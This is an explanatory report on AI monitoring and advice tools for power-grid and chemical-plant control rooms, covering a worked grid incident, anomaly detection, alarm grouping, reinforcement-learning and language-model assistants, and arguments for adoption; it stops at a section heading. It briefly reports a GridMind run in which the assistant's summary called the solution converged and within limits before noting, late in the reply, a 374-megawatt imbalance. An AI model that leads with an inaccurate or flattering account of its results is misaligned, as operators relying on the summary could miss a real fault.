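# AI monitoring and decision advice in critical infrastructure: benefits, misguided recommendations and assurance

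## How control rooms handle incidents and where AI advice enters

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, fuel pipelines, chemical and nuclear plants, railways and air traffic. People in control rooms monitor most of these systems, and they have used software to help them for decades. That software increasingly includes artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets sensor readings, explains what is happening and recommends what to do, while a person still makes the decision. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, presents such tools as a way to give control-room staff recommendations in real time, when minutes matter. Security agencies are warier. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in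 Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, accepts that AI can improve decisions but warns that models may stop matching the process they describe and that people or software may bypass safety procedures.

Governments officially list the sectors they consider critical, and a 2013 US presidential directive named sixteen. Some, such as financial services, run mainly on office computing. Energy, water and wastewater, dams, chemicals, nuclear plants and transport depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

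Mistakes with physical equipment are hard to undo. A company can often restore a corrupted database from a backup, but operators can't put released gas back in its tank, and contaminated water that has left the treatment works is already on its way to the taps. On the grid, an operator can close a switch seconds after opening it, but this reverses the mistake only if the rest of the network is still working. After a wide blackout, most power stations need outside electricity to restart, so companies restore the grid in sections over hours or days. Doing nothing can also cause a blackout if nobody relieves an overload.

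### The control room

Sensors in the field measure flows, pressures, temperatures, voltages and the positions of switches and valves. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings, displays them and sends commands back to the equipment. Power grid companies add calculation programs to SCADA and call the combination an energy management system. Even a small or medium-sized company running high-voltage lines receives thousands of measurements every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024).

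Operators watch all this and are responsible for acting on it. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, studied operators in the two rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland, from which Australia's energy market operator runs the grid in the country's east and south. A permanent video feed links the rooms, and each has two operators on shift. Every desk has seven screens. In training scenarios, the operators had 28 applications and used ten to twelve of them heavily. The applications tend to come from different software companies, connect poorly and show similar information in different ways, so operators have to combine the information themselves. The researchers put eye-tracking glasses on operators during training because ordinary shifts do not always include stressful work. One operator's investigation of an alarm took two and a half minutes and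 started with four separate displays: the alarm summary, the network diagram, the market system and SCADA.

An alarm is an automatic message that a reading has crossed a preset limit or that a device has changed state. Even regular weather can set off many alarms, as Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can read and act on. Written procedures cover the normal, abnormal and emergency conditions that the company has foreseen.

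Separate protective devices act without anyone's approval. On a grid these are protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on a line and open its circuit breakers when the readings pass a setting. A chemical plant has relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, and a nuclear reactor has a protection system that inserts the control rods. These devices protect equipment but do not guarantee service. A relay that disconnects one line to prevent damage can shift power onto neighbouring lines and overload them.

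### One incident, step by step

A single grid incident can illustrate many others. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) compared decisions in railways, air traffic and electricity networks. They found the decisions significantly similar in character, although the consequences differ by domain.

This example comes from a training simulator that Anderson and colleagues use for illustration. Its screen shows line 3 between Seattle and Renton out of service, and lines 1 and 2 loaded to about 70% of their thermal limit, above which a line overheats. Suppose the three lines are identical, power flows from Seattle to Renton by no other route, and line 3 has just failed. Before the failure, each line would have been carrying about 47% of its limit.

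The incident starts when a branch touches line 3. Relays detect the fault and open the breakers at both ends in a fraction of a second, before any operator acts. The power that line 3 was carrying moves at once to lines 1 and 2, raising their loading from 47% to 70%.

The operator then receives alarms for open breakers at Seattle and Renton, zero flow on line 3 and perhaps low voltage at Renton. In a storm, these are mixed with alarms from other faults. The operator has to work out which alarms describe the same event and whether the readings are correct. Experienced operators use quick checks. Zero flow suggests an open breaker, so they check whether the breaker is really open. They also check whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it.

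State estimation checks readings across the whole network by calculating the network's most likely condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. The program looks for the condition x (the voltage at every point) that minimizes the sum of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ² over all meters. Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if x were the true condition, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. More accurate meters therefore count for more. If two meters on line 1 read 700 and 712 megawatts, and the first has half the typical error of the second, the first gets four times the weight and the estimate is 702.4 megawatts. A reading that fits badly with all the others stands out as suspect.

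Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It simulates the loss of each important component in turn to see whether the rest of the network would stay within limits. Here, it shows that losing line 2 would force line 1 to carry all the power, about 140% of its limit. Nothing on the grid is overloaded now, but if line 2 failed, the relays would eventually trip line 1 as well. On a real network with longer routes available, the power would then shift to those routes and might overload them too. Engineers call this a cascade, and it can turn a local fault into a regional blackout.

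North American rules require a transmission company to assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. According to Anderson and colleagues, companies in practice do it every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a program fails to find a solution. If the grid exceeds a limit whose violation could destabilise a whole region, the rules allow 15 minutes to get back within it.

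Now the operator needs a remedy, and has three main ones:

- Redispatch changes which power stations produce how much. Less generation on the Seattle side and more on the Renton side would reduce the flow between them. To make the loss of line 2 survivable, the total flow has to fall from 140% to 100% of one line's limit, a cut of two sevenths.
- Switching changes the network itself, for instance by returning line 3 to service once the fault has cleared, or by connecting a capacitor to raise a low voltage.
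- Load shedding disconnects customers. It is quick, and operators do not treat it as unthinkable: Anderson and colleagues sum up their attitude as "customer load is just a tool" for keeping the wider grid alive. ERCOT resorted to it on a large scale in the cold of February 2021, when, by the figures that Kroposki gives, winter demand in Texas peaked at 69 gigawatts against an extreme-case figure of 67.

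Operators tend to make decisions in the way the psychologist Gary Klein first described in firefighters. They recognise a pattern from past events, think of one plausible action, imagine how it would play out, and consider another only if the first looks inadequate. They rarely list and score all the options. Grid operators also use computer simulations. They usually know which way an action will push the system, but how far is much harder to judge when the network is in an unusual state, so they depend on numerical tools for that.

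To carry out the remedy, the operator sends some commands through SCADA, but often has to phone instructions to power stations, neighbouring control rooms or a field crew, who repeat them back before acting. Sometimes the crew has to drive to a substation and turn a crank. Afterwards the operator checks the new readings and reruns the contingency analysis. If losing line 2 would no longer overload line 1, the incident is under control, though line 3 still needs repair.

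### Perception, comprehension, projection

Situational awareness means noticing what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. These three parts come from a model that the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley first developed largely with pilots in mind. The model has become standard in control-room research.

Her first level is perception. The operator sees that line 3 has turned white on the display and that the symbols for lines 1 and 2 have thickened. At the second level, comprehension, the operator understands that line 3 has really tripped, that the meter is not faulty, and that the line's load has moved to its neighbours. At the third level, projection, the operator realises that losing line 2 would now overload line 1.

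Each level depends on the one below. An operator who overlooks the white line in an alarm flood cannot comprehend what it means, and one who mistakes the zero reading for a broken meter will make projections as if line 3 were still carrying its share. An operator can also get the first two levels right and fail at the third, which is easy here because every reading on the screen is within its limit.

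### Four functions that a machine can take over

Endsley's levels describe a person's mental processes. Researchers mostly describe the machine's part of the work using a scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It divides the work into four functions, and a designer can choose how far to automate each one independently.

| Function | In the grid incident | Usual means today | What AI can add |
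|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Readings and breaker positions reach the screens | Sensors, SCADA | Estimates for missing readings, interpretation of camera images |
| Analysing information | Line 3 has tripped; losing line 2 would overload line 1 | State estimation, contingency analysis | Forecasts, detection of odd readings, grouping of alarms |
| Choosing an action | Redispatch in preference to load shedding | Experience, procedures, simulation | Proposed or ranked remedies |
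| Carrying out the action | Power stations change output, breakers move | Operators, field crews, relays | Direct commands to equipment |

AI monitoring belongs to the first two rows and AI advice to the third. In the fourth, the machine acts instead of advising. These systems already automate physical action. A protective relay, for example, performs all four functions for one narrow purpose, using a fixed rule that an engineer can write down and test. The new step is assigning the second and third functions to software whose rules nobody wrote out.

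"Choosing an action" can also be automated to different degrees, which Parasuraman and his colleagues ranked on a ten-step scale. Near the bottom, the computer offers a full set of options, then a narrowed selection, then a single suggestion. At the fifth step it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at the sixth it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the human. Much of what companies describe as decision support falls on steps two to five. *Digital Twin + AI*, a presentation on future grid control rooms (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), leaves the final decision to the operator, who must hold a certificate from the North American grid-reliability body.

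Monitoring and advice overlap more than the table shows. A program that ranks fifty alarms makes no explicit recommendation, but it strongly influences what the operator does next. How well the operator's approval works as a check depends partly on the time available. In air traffic, some planning tools recommend how to spread flights and controllers up to seven days ahead, which, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, gives people ample time to review the advice. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overload has much less time to check it, and more reason to fall into automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of looking at other evidence.

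### The kinds of AI involved

Several quite different technologies go by the name of AI in this field.

Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate something the operator does not know, such as this evening's demand or whether a transformer's temperature is abnormal. It provides only the estimate, and someone else decides how to respond.

Reinforcement learning trains a recommender by trial and error on a simulated network, rewarding actions that keep the network within its limits. The trained recommender takes in the network's current state and proposes an action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a version for power grids that also alerts the operator in advance when its confidence is low.

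A large language model (LLM) assistant is built on a model trained on text, and it can answer questions and call other software. An operator could ask it in plain words which alarms have a common cause, or tell it to run a contingency analysis and summarise the result.

An AI agent works toward a goal in steps, choosing its own tools and adjusting to the result of each step. With read-only access, it can investigate an alarm and report back. If it can also issue SCADA commands, it can switch equipment itself.

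Choi and colleagues envisage a "virtual assistant" in which a language model takes the operator's request, coordinates forecasting and simulation tools, and returns a recommendation with references. Their laboratory, NREL, has named a language model for the electric grid eGridGPT. Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool to enter a transmission company's control room. GridOptions sets out a range of possible actions with the evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject, so that operators keep using their own expertise.

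Grid operators in the United States mostly come from line crews, substations or military reactor rooms. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new tools and insistent on extreme consistency, availability and accuracy. They think of each piece of equipment as having its own characteristic sound, vibration and temperature, some of which no sensor records.

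## How AI systems assess a situation and recommend an action

An advisory system for a control room is usually a chain of programs. The first cleans the sensor readings and the next looks for anything abnormal. Others group the alarms, forecast the next minutes or hours, generate possible actions, test them in a simulator, rank them and display them. Some use AI and others use ordinary engineering calculations. Each program depends on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can result in the operator seeing a well-presented recommendation for the wrong problem.

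### Cleaning the readings and spotting an anomaly

Sensors fail, lose their calibration and lose contact. Data-cleaning programs discard impossible values, fill short gaps and align readings that arrived at different times. On a transmission grid, state estimation already does much of this without AI. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, write that it solves around 99.9% of cases in transmission control rooms, typically within 60 seconds. In a harder case they describe, a meter shows 58 megawatts on a line whose circuit breakers both read as open. No power can flow through an open breaker, so either the meter is wrong or the computer's record of the breakers is out of date. They propose training a generative model on network data with parts hidden, so that it learns to fill in missing readings, but they give no test results.

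To detect an anomaly, a program typically predicts what a reading should be and measures how far the real one is from the prediction. If yₜ is the reading at time t and ŷₜ is the prediction, the program raises a flag when

|yₜ − ŷₜ| > τ

where τ is a threshold. Engineers often set τ at a multiple of σ, the typical prediction error in normal operation. Suppose a model predicts from the load and the weather that a transformer should be at 62 °C, and σ is 1.5 degrees. With τ at 3σ, or 4.5 degrees, a reading of 68 °C raises a flag and one of 65 °C does not. An ordinary alarm with a fixed limit of 90 °C would stay silent in both cases, which is why this method can give earlier warning.

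If the errors follow a bell curve, a 3σ threshold wrongly flags about 0.27% of normal readings. A program that checks 1,000 readings a minute would raise nearly three false flags every minute. A higher threshold, or a rule that requires several odd readings in a row, reduces the false flags but delays the real ones. Using more than one prediction also helps. In their slides on future control rooms, Choi and colleagues suggest comparing a measurement with the physics of its own substation, with neighbouring substations and with a machine-learning forecast.

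### Grouping alarms by probable cause

One fault can set off many alarms. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators can receive more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the 2021 Texas winter storm, compared with about 1,000 on a normal day. They write that utilities have been asking their software suppliers for more than a decade to solve the problem, without much progress.

A grouping program first collects alarms that are close in time and come from connected equipment. It then compares possible causes by how well each one explains the whole group. In the Seattle–Renton incident, the operator received alarms for open breakers at both ends of line 3 and for zero flow. A tripped line would explain all of these alarms, while a broken meter would explain only the zero flow. Suppose broken meters are ten times as common as tripped lines, and the full set of alarms appears in 90%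 of trips but in only one in 10,000 cases of a broken meter. The odds in favour of a trip are (1 × 0.9) to (10 × 0.0001), or 900 to 1. The display can show "line 3 tripped" as a single entry, with the separate alarms underneath.

The program can only choose among causes that somebody has listed or that appeared in its training data. A failed communications unit can also produce a burst of alarms, and if that cause is missing from both, the program will attribute the burst to something else. Choi and colleagues suggest that generative AI could also link each group of alarms to an action, but this too is a proposal.

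### From a forecast to a ranked list

A remedy takes time to work, so the system has to predict how the situation will change. Suppose rising evening demand increases the flow from Seattle to Renton by 10%. Lines 1 and 2 go from 70% to 77% of their limits, and the loss of line 2 would now load line 1 to 154% of its limit instead of 140%. A redispatch that was just large enough before the increase would then leave line 1 at 114%. Because the forecast may be wrong, newer tools produce a range of possible futures, and a cautiously designed system tests each action against several of them.

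Candidate actions can come from written procedures, past incidents, an optimisation program or a trained AI model. A simulator applies each action to a copy of the network and reruns the contingency analysis. The system then discards any action that leaves a limit broken.

Ranking the remaining plans requires a judgement about priorities. One plan may remove the whole overload with six switching steps, while another may remove most of it with one. To combine security, cost and simplicity into a single score, someone has to choose how much weight each gets. The alternative is to show the operator every plan that no other plan beats on all counts (the Pareto set) and let them choose.

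GridOptions, the tool already in use in a transmission control room, offers operators a choice of plans for the next 24 hours that strike different balances between security and complexity. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it does not yet estimate how uncertain its advice is, let operators enter their own plan for comparison, or connect with the other control-room software. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) gives a technical reason for offering several plans. The quick calculations inside such tools leave out factors such as system stability, so the top-ranked plan may fail in a fuller simulation while another passes.

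### A worked example: the formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built nearly the whole chain from assessing a situation to recommending an action for a simulated chemical plant. The plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms plus some irrelevant ones. Earlier aids for nuclear control rooms relied on fixed rules, which the researchers considered hard to apply in uncertain situations. They wanted a system that uses probabilities but that people can still inspect.

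Two of the three scenarios concern a tank in which nitrogen fills the space above a liquid. As a pump draws the liquid out, more nitrogen has to flow in to maintain the pressure. The tank can implode if the pressure falls too low and explode if it rises too high.

The core of the system is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of linked boxes. Some boxes hold uncertain quantities, such as the pressure or the presence of a fault. Others hold decisions, such as whether to leave the nitrogen valve in automatic mode. The rest hold utilities, which are the costs of possible outcomes, such as about a million dollars for a tank explosion. Each uncertain quantity has a table of probabilities that depends only on the boxes linked to it. The researchers filled many of these tables from physical equations. For the tank pressure, they used the gas law, sampling 25 values from each interval of gas mass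 and volume and counting how many of the resulting pressures fell in each range. The diagram is dynamic because it repeats for ten one-minute steps, so it forecasts ten minutes ahead.

In the first scenario the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen flow drops. The system detects this without a simple threshold on the flow. It calculates whether the observations fit together:

conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × P(ε₂) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ) ]

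The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the observations together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the model's probability of seeing them together. A logarithm above zero indicates a conflict. In an invented example, a valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but the two coincide only 0.5% of the time because automatic mode normally holds the flow near 4 cubic metres an hour (m³/h). The fraction is (0.9 × 0.05) / 0.005 = 9, and its natural logarithm is 2.2, so there is a conflict.

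The system then looks for a fault that removes the conflict. Suppose a valve fault has a prior probability of 0.6%, and automatic mode, low flow and a valve fault occur together 0.45% of the time. Adding the fault lowers the fraction to 0.00027 / 0.0045 = 0.06 and its logarithm to −2.8, which removes the conflict. Given automatic mode and low flow, the probability of a valve fault rises from 0.6% to 90%.

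Next, the system compares the possible decisions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σⱼ U(a, hⱼ) × P(hⱼ | ε)

For each action a, this adds up the utility of every possible outcome hⱼ, weighted by its probability given the evidence. If staying in automatic mode carried a 2% risk of a million-dollar accident, its expected cost would be $20,000. An action that lowered the risk to 0.1% would bring that down to $1,000. In the actual scenario, the best decision is to switch to manual and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h.

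That range is wide because the diagram works with intervals. Finer intervals would make the diagram more precise but also much larger. A box with ten states that depends on two others with ten states each needs 1,000 probabilities, and doubling the number of states in each box raises this to 8,000. The researchers therefore added reinforcement-learning agents to choose an exact value. An agent uses current and previous readings and recent operator actions, and during training its reward falls with every unit the process deviates from its target. In this scenario it chooses 5.6 m³/h. The system displays the agent's number only if it lies inside the diagram's interval. Otherwise, the operator sees the interval alone.

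The interval check limits what a badly trained agent can do, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, as the second scenario shows. The nitrogen flow is low again, this time because the primary supply has failed. At first the diagram can't distinguish the two faults, and the system diagnoses a control valve fault. When it re-evaluates ten seconds later, the flow still doesn't match its set point, so a new conflict appears and the system changes its diagnosis to a failed primary supply. It recommends switching to the backup, which takes two minutes to start. Meanwhile the flow is between 0 and 1.5 m³/h, so the system also recommends reducing the pump power to slow the fall in pressure. An operator who acted on the first diagnosis would have adjusted a valve with no supply behind it. The correction came quickly because the tank responds within seconds. In a process that takes an hour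 to respond, the same design could leave the wrong diagnosis on the screen for much longer.

In the third scenario, a temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section. The system recommends a manual adjustment and, if that doesn't help, tells the operator to call the supervisor, who sends someone into the field. It also suggests cooling-water settings to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair. The researchers judged it infeasible to model the entire process, so they built a smaller model for this scenario alone. All three faults were therefore ones the designers had prepared for. In the trials, also run in the simulator, 48 volunteers, mostly students, worked with or without the advice. Those who had it generally reacted faster but scored lower on one measure of situational awareness.

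### Reinforcement learning for grid congestion

A grid is congested when a line carries more power than its limit, or would do so after a failure. The grid company can fix this through redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output. Switching often costs almost nothing because it reroutes power through existing equipment, but it is hard to work out which switches to change.

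For a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, the state is the set of line loadings, voltages, generator outputs and switch positions. The actions are the changes that an operator could make. After each action the simulator calculates the new state and a reward, and over many runs the program learns a value Q for every combination of state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

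Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. An action is therefore valuable if it helps now or leads to a state where good actions are still possible.

The designer's choice of reward strongly affects what the program learns. A simple reward adds up 1 − ρ² over the lines in service, where ρ is a line's loading as a fraction of its limit. With line 3 out and lines 1 and 2 at 70%, the total is 1.02. With line 3 back and all three at 47%, it is 2.35, so the program learns to reconnect the line. But this reward doesn't account for the next failure. Two lines at 70% score reasonably well, even though losing either would overload the other. The program learns to guard against that only if the simulator keeps disconnecting lines during training, or if the designer includes contingency results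 in the reward.

The number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of substations. A large substation typically has two heavy conductors, called busbars, and each line, generator or customer supply can connect to either. Six connections allow 32 distinct arrangements, and ten substations of that size allow 32¹⁰, about a million billion. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the upper bound for a test grid with 186 lines at 2⁵³², a number with 161 digits. No program can try them all, and an operator usually needs a sequence of actions, which multiplies the possibilities again.

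That test grid came from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission company RTE started in 2019. Entrants trained programs to keep a simulated grid running in five-minute steps for days or weeks of simulated time, and a blackout ended the run. Later editions used larger grids and added an opponent that disconnected lines. Successful entries commonly cut the list of possible actions to a manageable number, used a neural network to pick the promising ones and simulated those before acting.

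In the competitions, the program ran the grid itself, while the 2022 AlphaZero work adapted the same approach to advise an operator. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for board games, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. When the simulated grid enters an unsafe state, the program searches for switching sequences that would relieve it and gives the operator a ranked list. The operator can test each option in a power-flow simulation and makes the final choice. The developers evaluated the agent on the competition grid and presented the adviser as a demonstration, not as a control-room product.

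Since then, some of the work closest to real operation has relied on search and optimisation, including GridOptions and *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The latter uses planning data from two European transmission companies. The larger of their two grids has about 168,600 possible switching actions, which form some 14 billion pairs. The program keeps a varied set of good grid arrangements, changes them at random and retains the improvements. It is meant to finish within 15 minutes, which is fast enough for planning later hours but too slow for an operator who has 15 minutes to clear an overload.

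No one yet knows how close such plans come to the best possible. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), which attributes GridOptions to the transmission company TenneT, notes that day-ahead switching still lacked an exact method to measure approximate ones against. It offers one but does not compare it numerically with GridOptions.

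### Language models that leave the arithmetic to a solver

A large language model can give a convincing but wrong figure for the load on a power line, so most grid assistants pass the calculations to a power-flow solver. This conventional program takes the generation, demand and switch positions and finds the voltages and flows at which the power entering every point equals the power leaving it.

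When an operator asks what would happen if line 2 failed, the language model selects a function, such as contingency analysis, and fills in the line number. Ordinary code then checks the format of the request, runs the solver and returns labelled results, which the language model turns into a reply. Many recent systems connect the language model to this code through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to other software. *Grid-Orch* (2026), for example, uses it to offer 36 simulation functions for local distribution grids, and checks each request against a template. A template check stops a request with a missing number, but not a correctly written request about the wrong line.

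The main systems differ in how much they leave to the solver:

- eGridGPT, NREL's planned control-room assistant, would use a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid that takes in live measurements) to check each answer before the operator acts on it.
- GridMind, which Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, has one agent for scheduling power stations at least cost and another for contingency analysis. It takes every number in a reply from stored solver output.
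- Grid-Agent, by Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, goes on to propose remedies. One agent plans, a second applies the plan to a copy of the network, and a third reruns the analysis and reverses the changes if they failed to help.
- GAIA is the exception. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GAIA*, trained the open language model LLaMA2 on 160,000 questions and answers, 85% of them generated from grid simulations. GAIA then answers in text by itself, with no solver call described. It has learned from past calculations but does not make new ones.

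RTE, the company behind the competitions, published its own version in July 2026. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connect agents to pypowsybl, a simulator that RTE uses internally. They had to solve problems that small demonstrations avoid. The server has to keep track of which version of the network the user is working on, because a grid study changes the network many times. It also has to filter out non-binding limits to shorten results that are too long for a language model to process. Users can export the steps as a script and audit them. The system is meant to help engineers with grid studies, not to control the grid live.

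| System | Described by | Where it was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | Choi and colleagues | Design only | No trial results |
| GridMind | Jin and colleagues | Benchmark networks, 14 to 300 nodes | All six language models solved the 118-node scheduling task |
| Grid-Agent | Zhang and colleagues | Benchmark networks, up to 69 nodes | Resolved 44% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the language model |
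| GAIA | Cheng and colleagues | Benchmark questions, with GPT-4 as the grader | Beat LLaMA2 on most measures |
| RTE's interface | Picault and Goubet | Benchmark networks and full-size RTE grids, offline | Completed a contingency analysis; no success rate yet |

None of these tests took place in live operation, and most used small networks. NREL's model of the western North American grid has almost 16,000 nodes.

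Grid-Agent's success rates come from comparing language models with each other. The paper describes the work as exploratory and leaves the comparison with conventional optimisation for later. Its permitted remedies include placing a battery at a chosen point on the network, which a control-room operator can't normally do during an incident. GAIA's largest version scored 9.75 for safety on power-dispatch questions but only 5.9 for factual accuracy, against 7.4 for GPT-4, so a high safety score doesn't mean the answers are correct.

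GridMind shows that language models can give different recommendations even when a solver calculates the numbers. Five of the six models tested listed the same five lines as the most critical on the 118-node network, with a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a slightly different list and a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found stress that the others missed, but say that they had no reference answer for this task. The results varied because the language models chose what to calculate and how to rank it. The network has only 186 lines and transformers, so a conventional program could have simulated every outage and sorted the results.

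Letting the model check and revise its work seems to matter a great deal. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a 2026 tutorial, describes a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a single attempt at repairing faulty grid states. It removed every violation in 23% of the cases in one group and in none of the cases in the other two. But Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can accumulate from one step to the next. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole sequence is right only 82% of the time.

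Newer work focuses on engineering studies, where people have time to review the results. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which is unrelated to GridMind, assesses requests to connect new equipment to the grid. It checks its finished reply against the solver's output, and it passed 49 of 56 test cases. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) linked current language models to PSS/E, a simulator widely used in the industry. Both versions of their system completed representative planning tasks on public data.

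### What a solver check catches and what it misses

A solver check is good at catching actions that break a limit. Suppose an assistant recommends reducing the flow from Seattle to Renton by a fifth. The solver calculates that losing line 2 would still load line 1 to 112% of its limit, so the system rejects the advice or tries again, however persuasive the explanation was. The same check catches a switching action that fixes one line but overloads another.

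The check fails if the solver uses an incorrect model of the network. Suppose line 3 is out of service, but the model still shows it in service. The solver then calculates that losing line 2 would leave two lines at 70% each, and reports that the grid is secure. In reality, one line would be left, at 140%. The arithmetic is correct, so running it again or asking a second language model to review it gives the same answer as long as both use the same network model. Bad readings and outdated records can both cause this error.

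Sometimes the output contains a sign that something is wrong. In one logged GridMind run, the solver reported success and no broken limits, but total generation was 3,868 megawatts and total demand was 4,242. Generation should slightly exceed demand to cover losses, so about 374 megawatts were unaccounted for. Near the end of its reply, after a summary that listed the solution as converged and the limits as respected, the assistant mentioned the gap and suggested that the program might have scaled or reported the demand inconsistently.

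A solver also can't test what its model leaves out. If a repair crew is working on line 3, returning the line to service could kill them, but a power-flow calculation won't show that danger unless somebody has entered the crew's safety lock in the system. Without that entry, returning line 3 to service looks like the best remedy, because loading on every line would drop to 47% and the grid could survive the loss of another line.

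## The case for using AI in control rooms now

Supporters of AI advice accept that it can be wrong, even when a solver checks the arithmetic. They compare operators who have the advice with today's operators, who work from alarm lists and separate screens and also make mistakes. If a bad incident already overwhelms today's operators, supporters argue, an imperfect assistant can still help, and waiting for a perfect one means accepting accidents and blackouts in the meantime.

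### Incidents that outrun human attention

Control-room engineers often cite the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm that morning upset several of the refinery's units, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise them. The outlet valve of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open, so liquid flowed in but could not leave. The excess went through the relief system into a drum that led to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The drum overfilled and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people and causing about £48 million of damage.

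Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system had 2,040 alarms and displayed 87% of them as high priority, so the priorities barely helped the operators choose which to read. No screen gave an overview of the process. The investigators recommended displays that compare the flow into a vessel with the flow out, which would have exposed the blocked outlet long before the last 11 minutes.

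An alarm-grouping program might have put most of those messages under one heading, such as "vessel filling, outlet blocked", and supporters want AI to do this kind of grouping. But software can compare inflow with outflow by simple subtraction, and an engineer can correct bad alarm priorities without machine learning. Supporters can reply that the industry has had three decades to make these fixes and still has alarm floods. Kroposki, who directs power-systems research at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), uses a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour to explain why the laboratory is developing eGridGPT. That is about 17 alarms a minute, compared with 25 at Milford Haven.

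Kroposki divides an operator's work into scheduling for the next day, adjusting during the day and handling emergencies, and thinks operators need help most in emergencies. His slides give an example using SEA-IT, an experimental alarm tool. An operator who sees a confusing event asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. It reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the communications link. It also reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to rerun the power-flow calculation and redispatch generation. Finally, it warns that the grid may be approaching the first level of an energy emergency and brings up the official procedure. The operator answers yes or no to each offer. The example illustrates the design and includes no trial results.

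Supporters also argue that the grid is becoming harder to follow. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units, and the output of a growing share depends on the weather. Batteries require operators to watch how much energy is left by the minute, which was rarely necessary with older power stations. A 100-megawatt battery holding 50 megawatt-hours can run at full power for only half an hour before something else has to replace it. Some large computing sites also cut their consumption sharply when the price of electricity rises, so a forecast based mainly on temperature and time of day can miss the change.

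ERCOT considers methods that rely on past data and linear models inadequate for these patterns. It also has to restrict what it studies in real time because one of its programs runs too slowly to cover more. The program looks for the cheapest way to generate power that would keep the grid within limits after a failure. Machine learning might speed up the calculation and let operators examine more cases. Utility Dive reports that other utilities and system operators are turning to AI for similar reasons, as growing demand threatens reliability.

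### The operator keeps the decision

The second argument is that an advisory tool adds information without removing a safeguard, so a bad recommendation wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The relays, written procedures and contingency analysis stay in place, and the operator can test the tool's recommendation and ignore it.

The most authoritative version of this position comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada. NERC surveyed the industry for its November 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, and concluded that companies had already begun to use AI in real-time operations. It supports that use under certain conditions and says the operator should have the final input.

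A human operator can have "final input" at several steps of the ten-step automation scale, from choosing among options to approving a single suggestion. Critics object that automation bias makes human approval a weak safeguard. Supporters' claim that AI advice removes no safeguard depends on that approval being a real check.

*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by a working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-grid engineers, favours AI tools that support decisions in control rooms. But the group warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how the AI's output affects operations. It also points to finance, where AI is already widespread and the World Economic Forum has raised concerns about over-reliance on technology and a shrinking role for human judgment.

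### In use, on trial and on paper

NERC is right that AI use has begun, but most documented use is in forecasting. Tools that recommend an action are much rarer.

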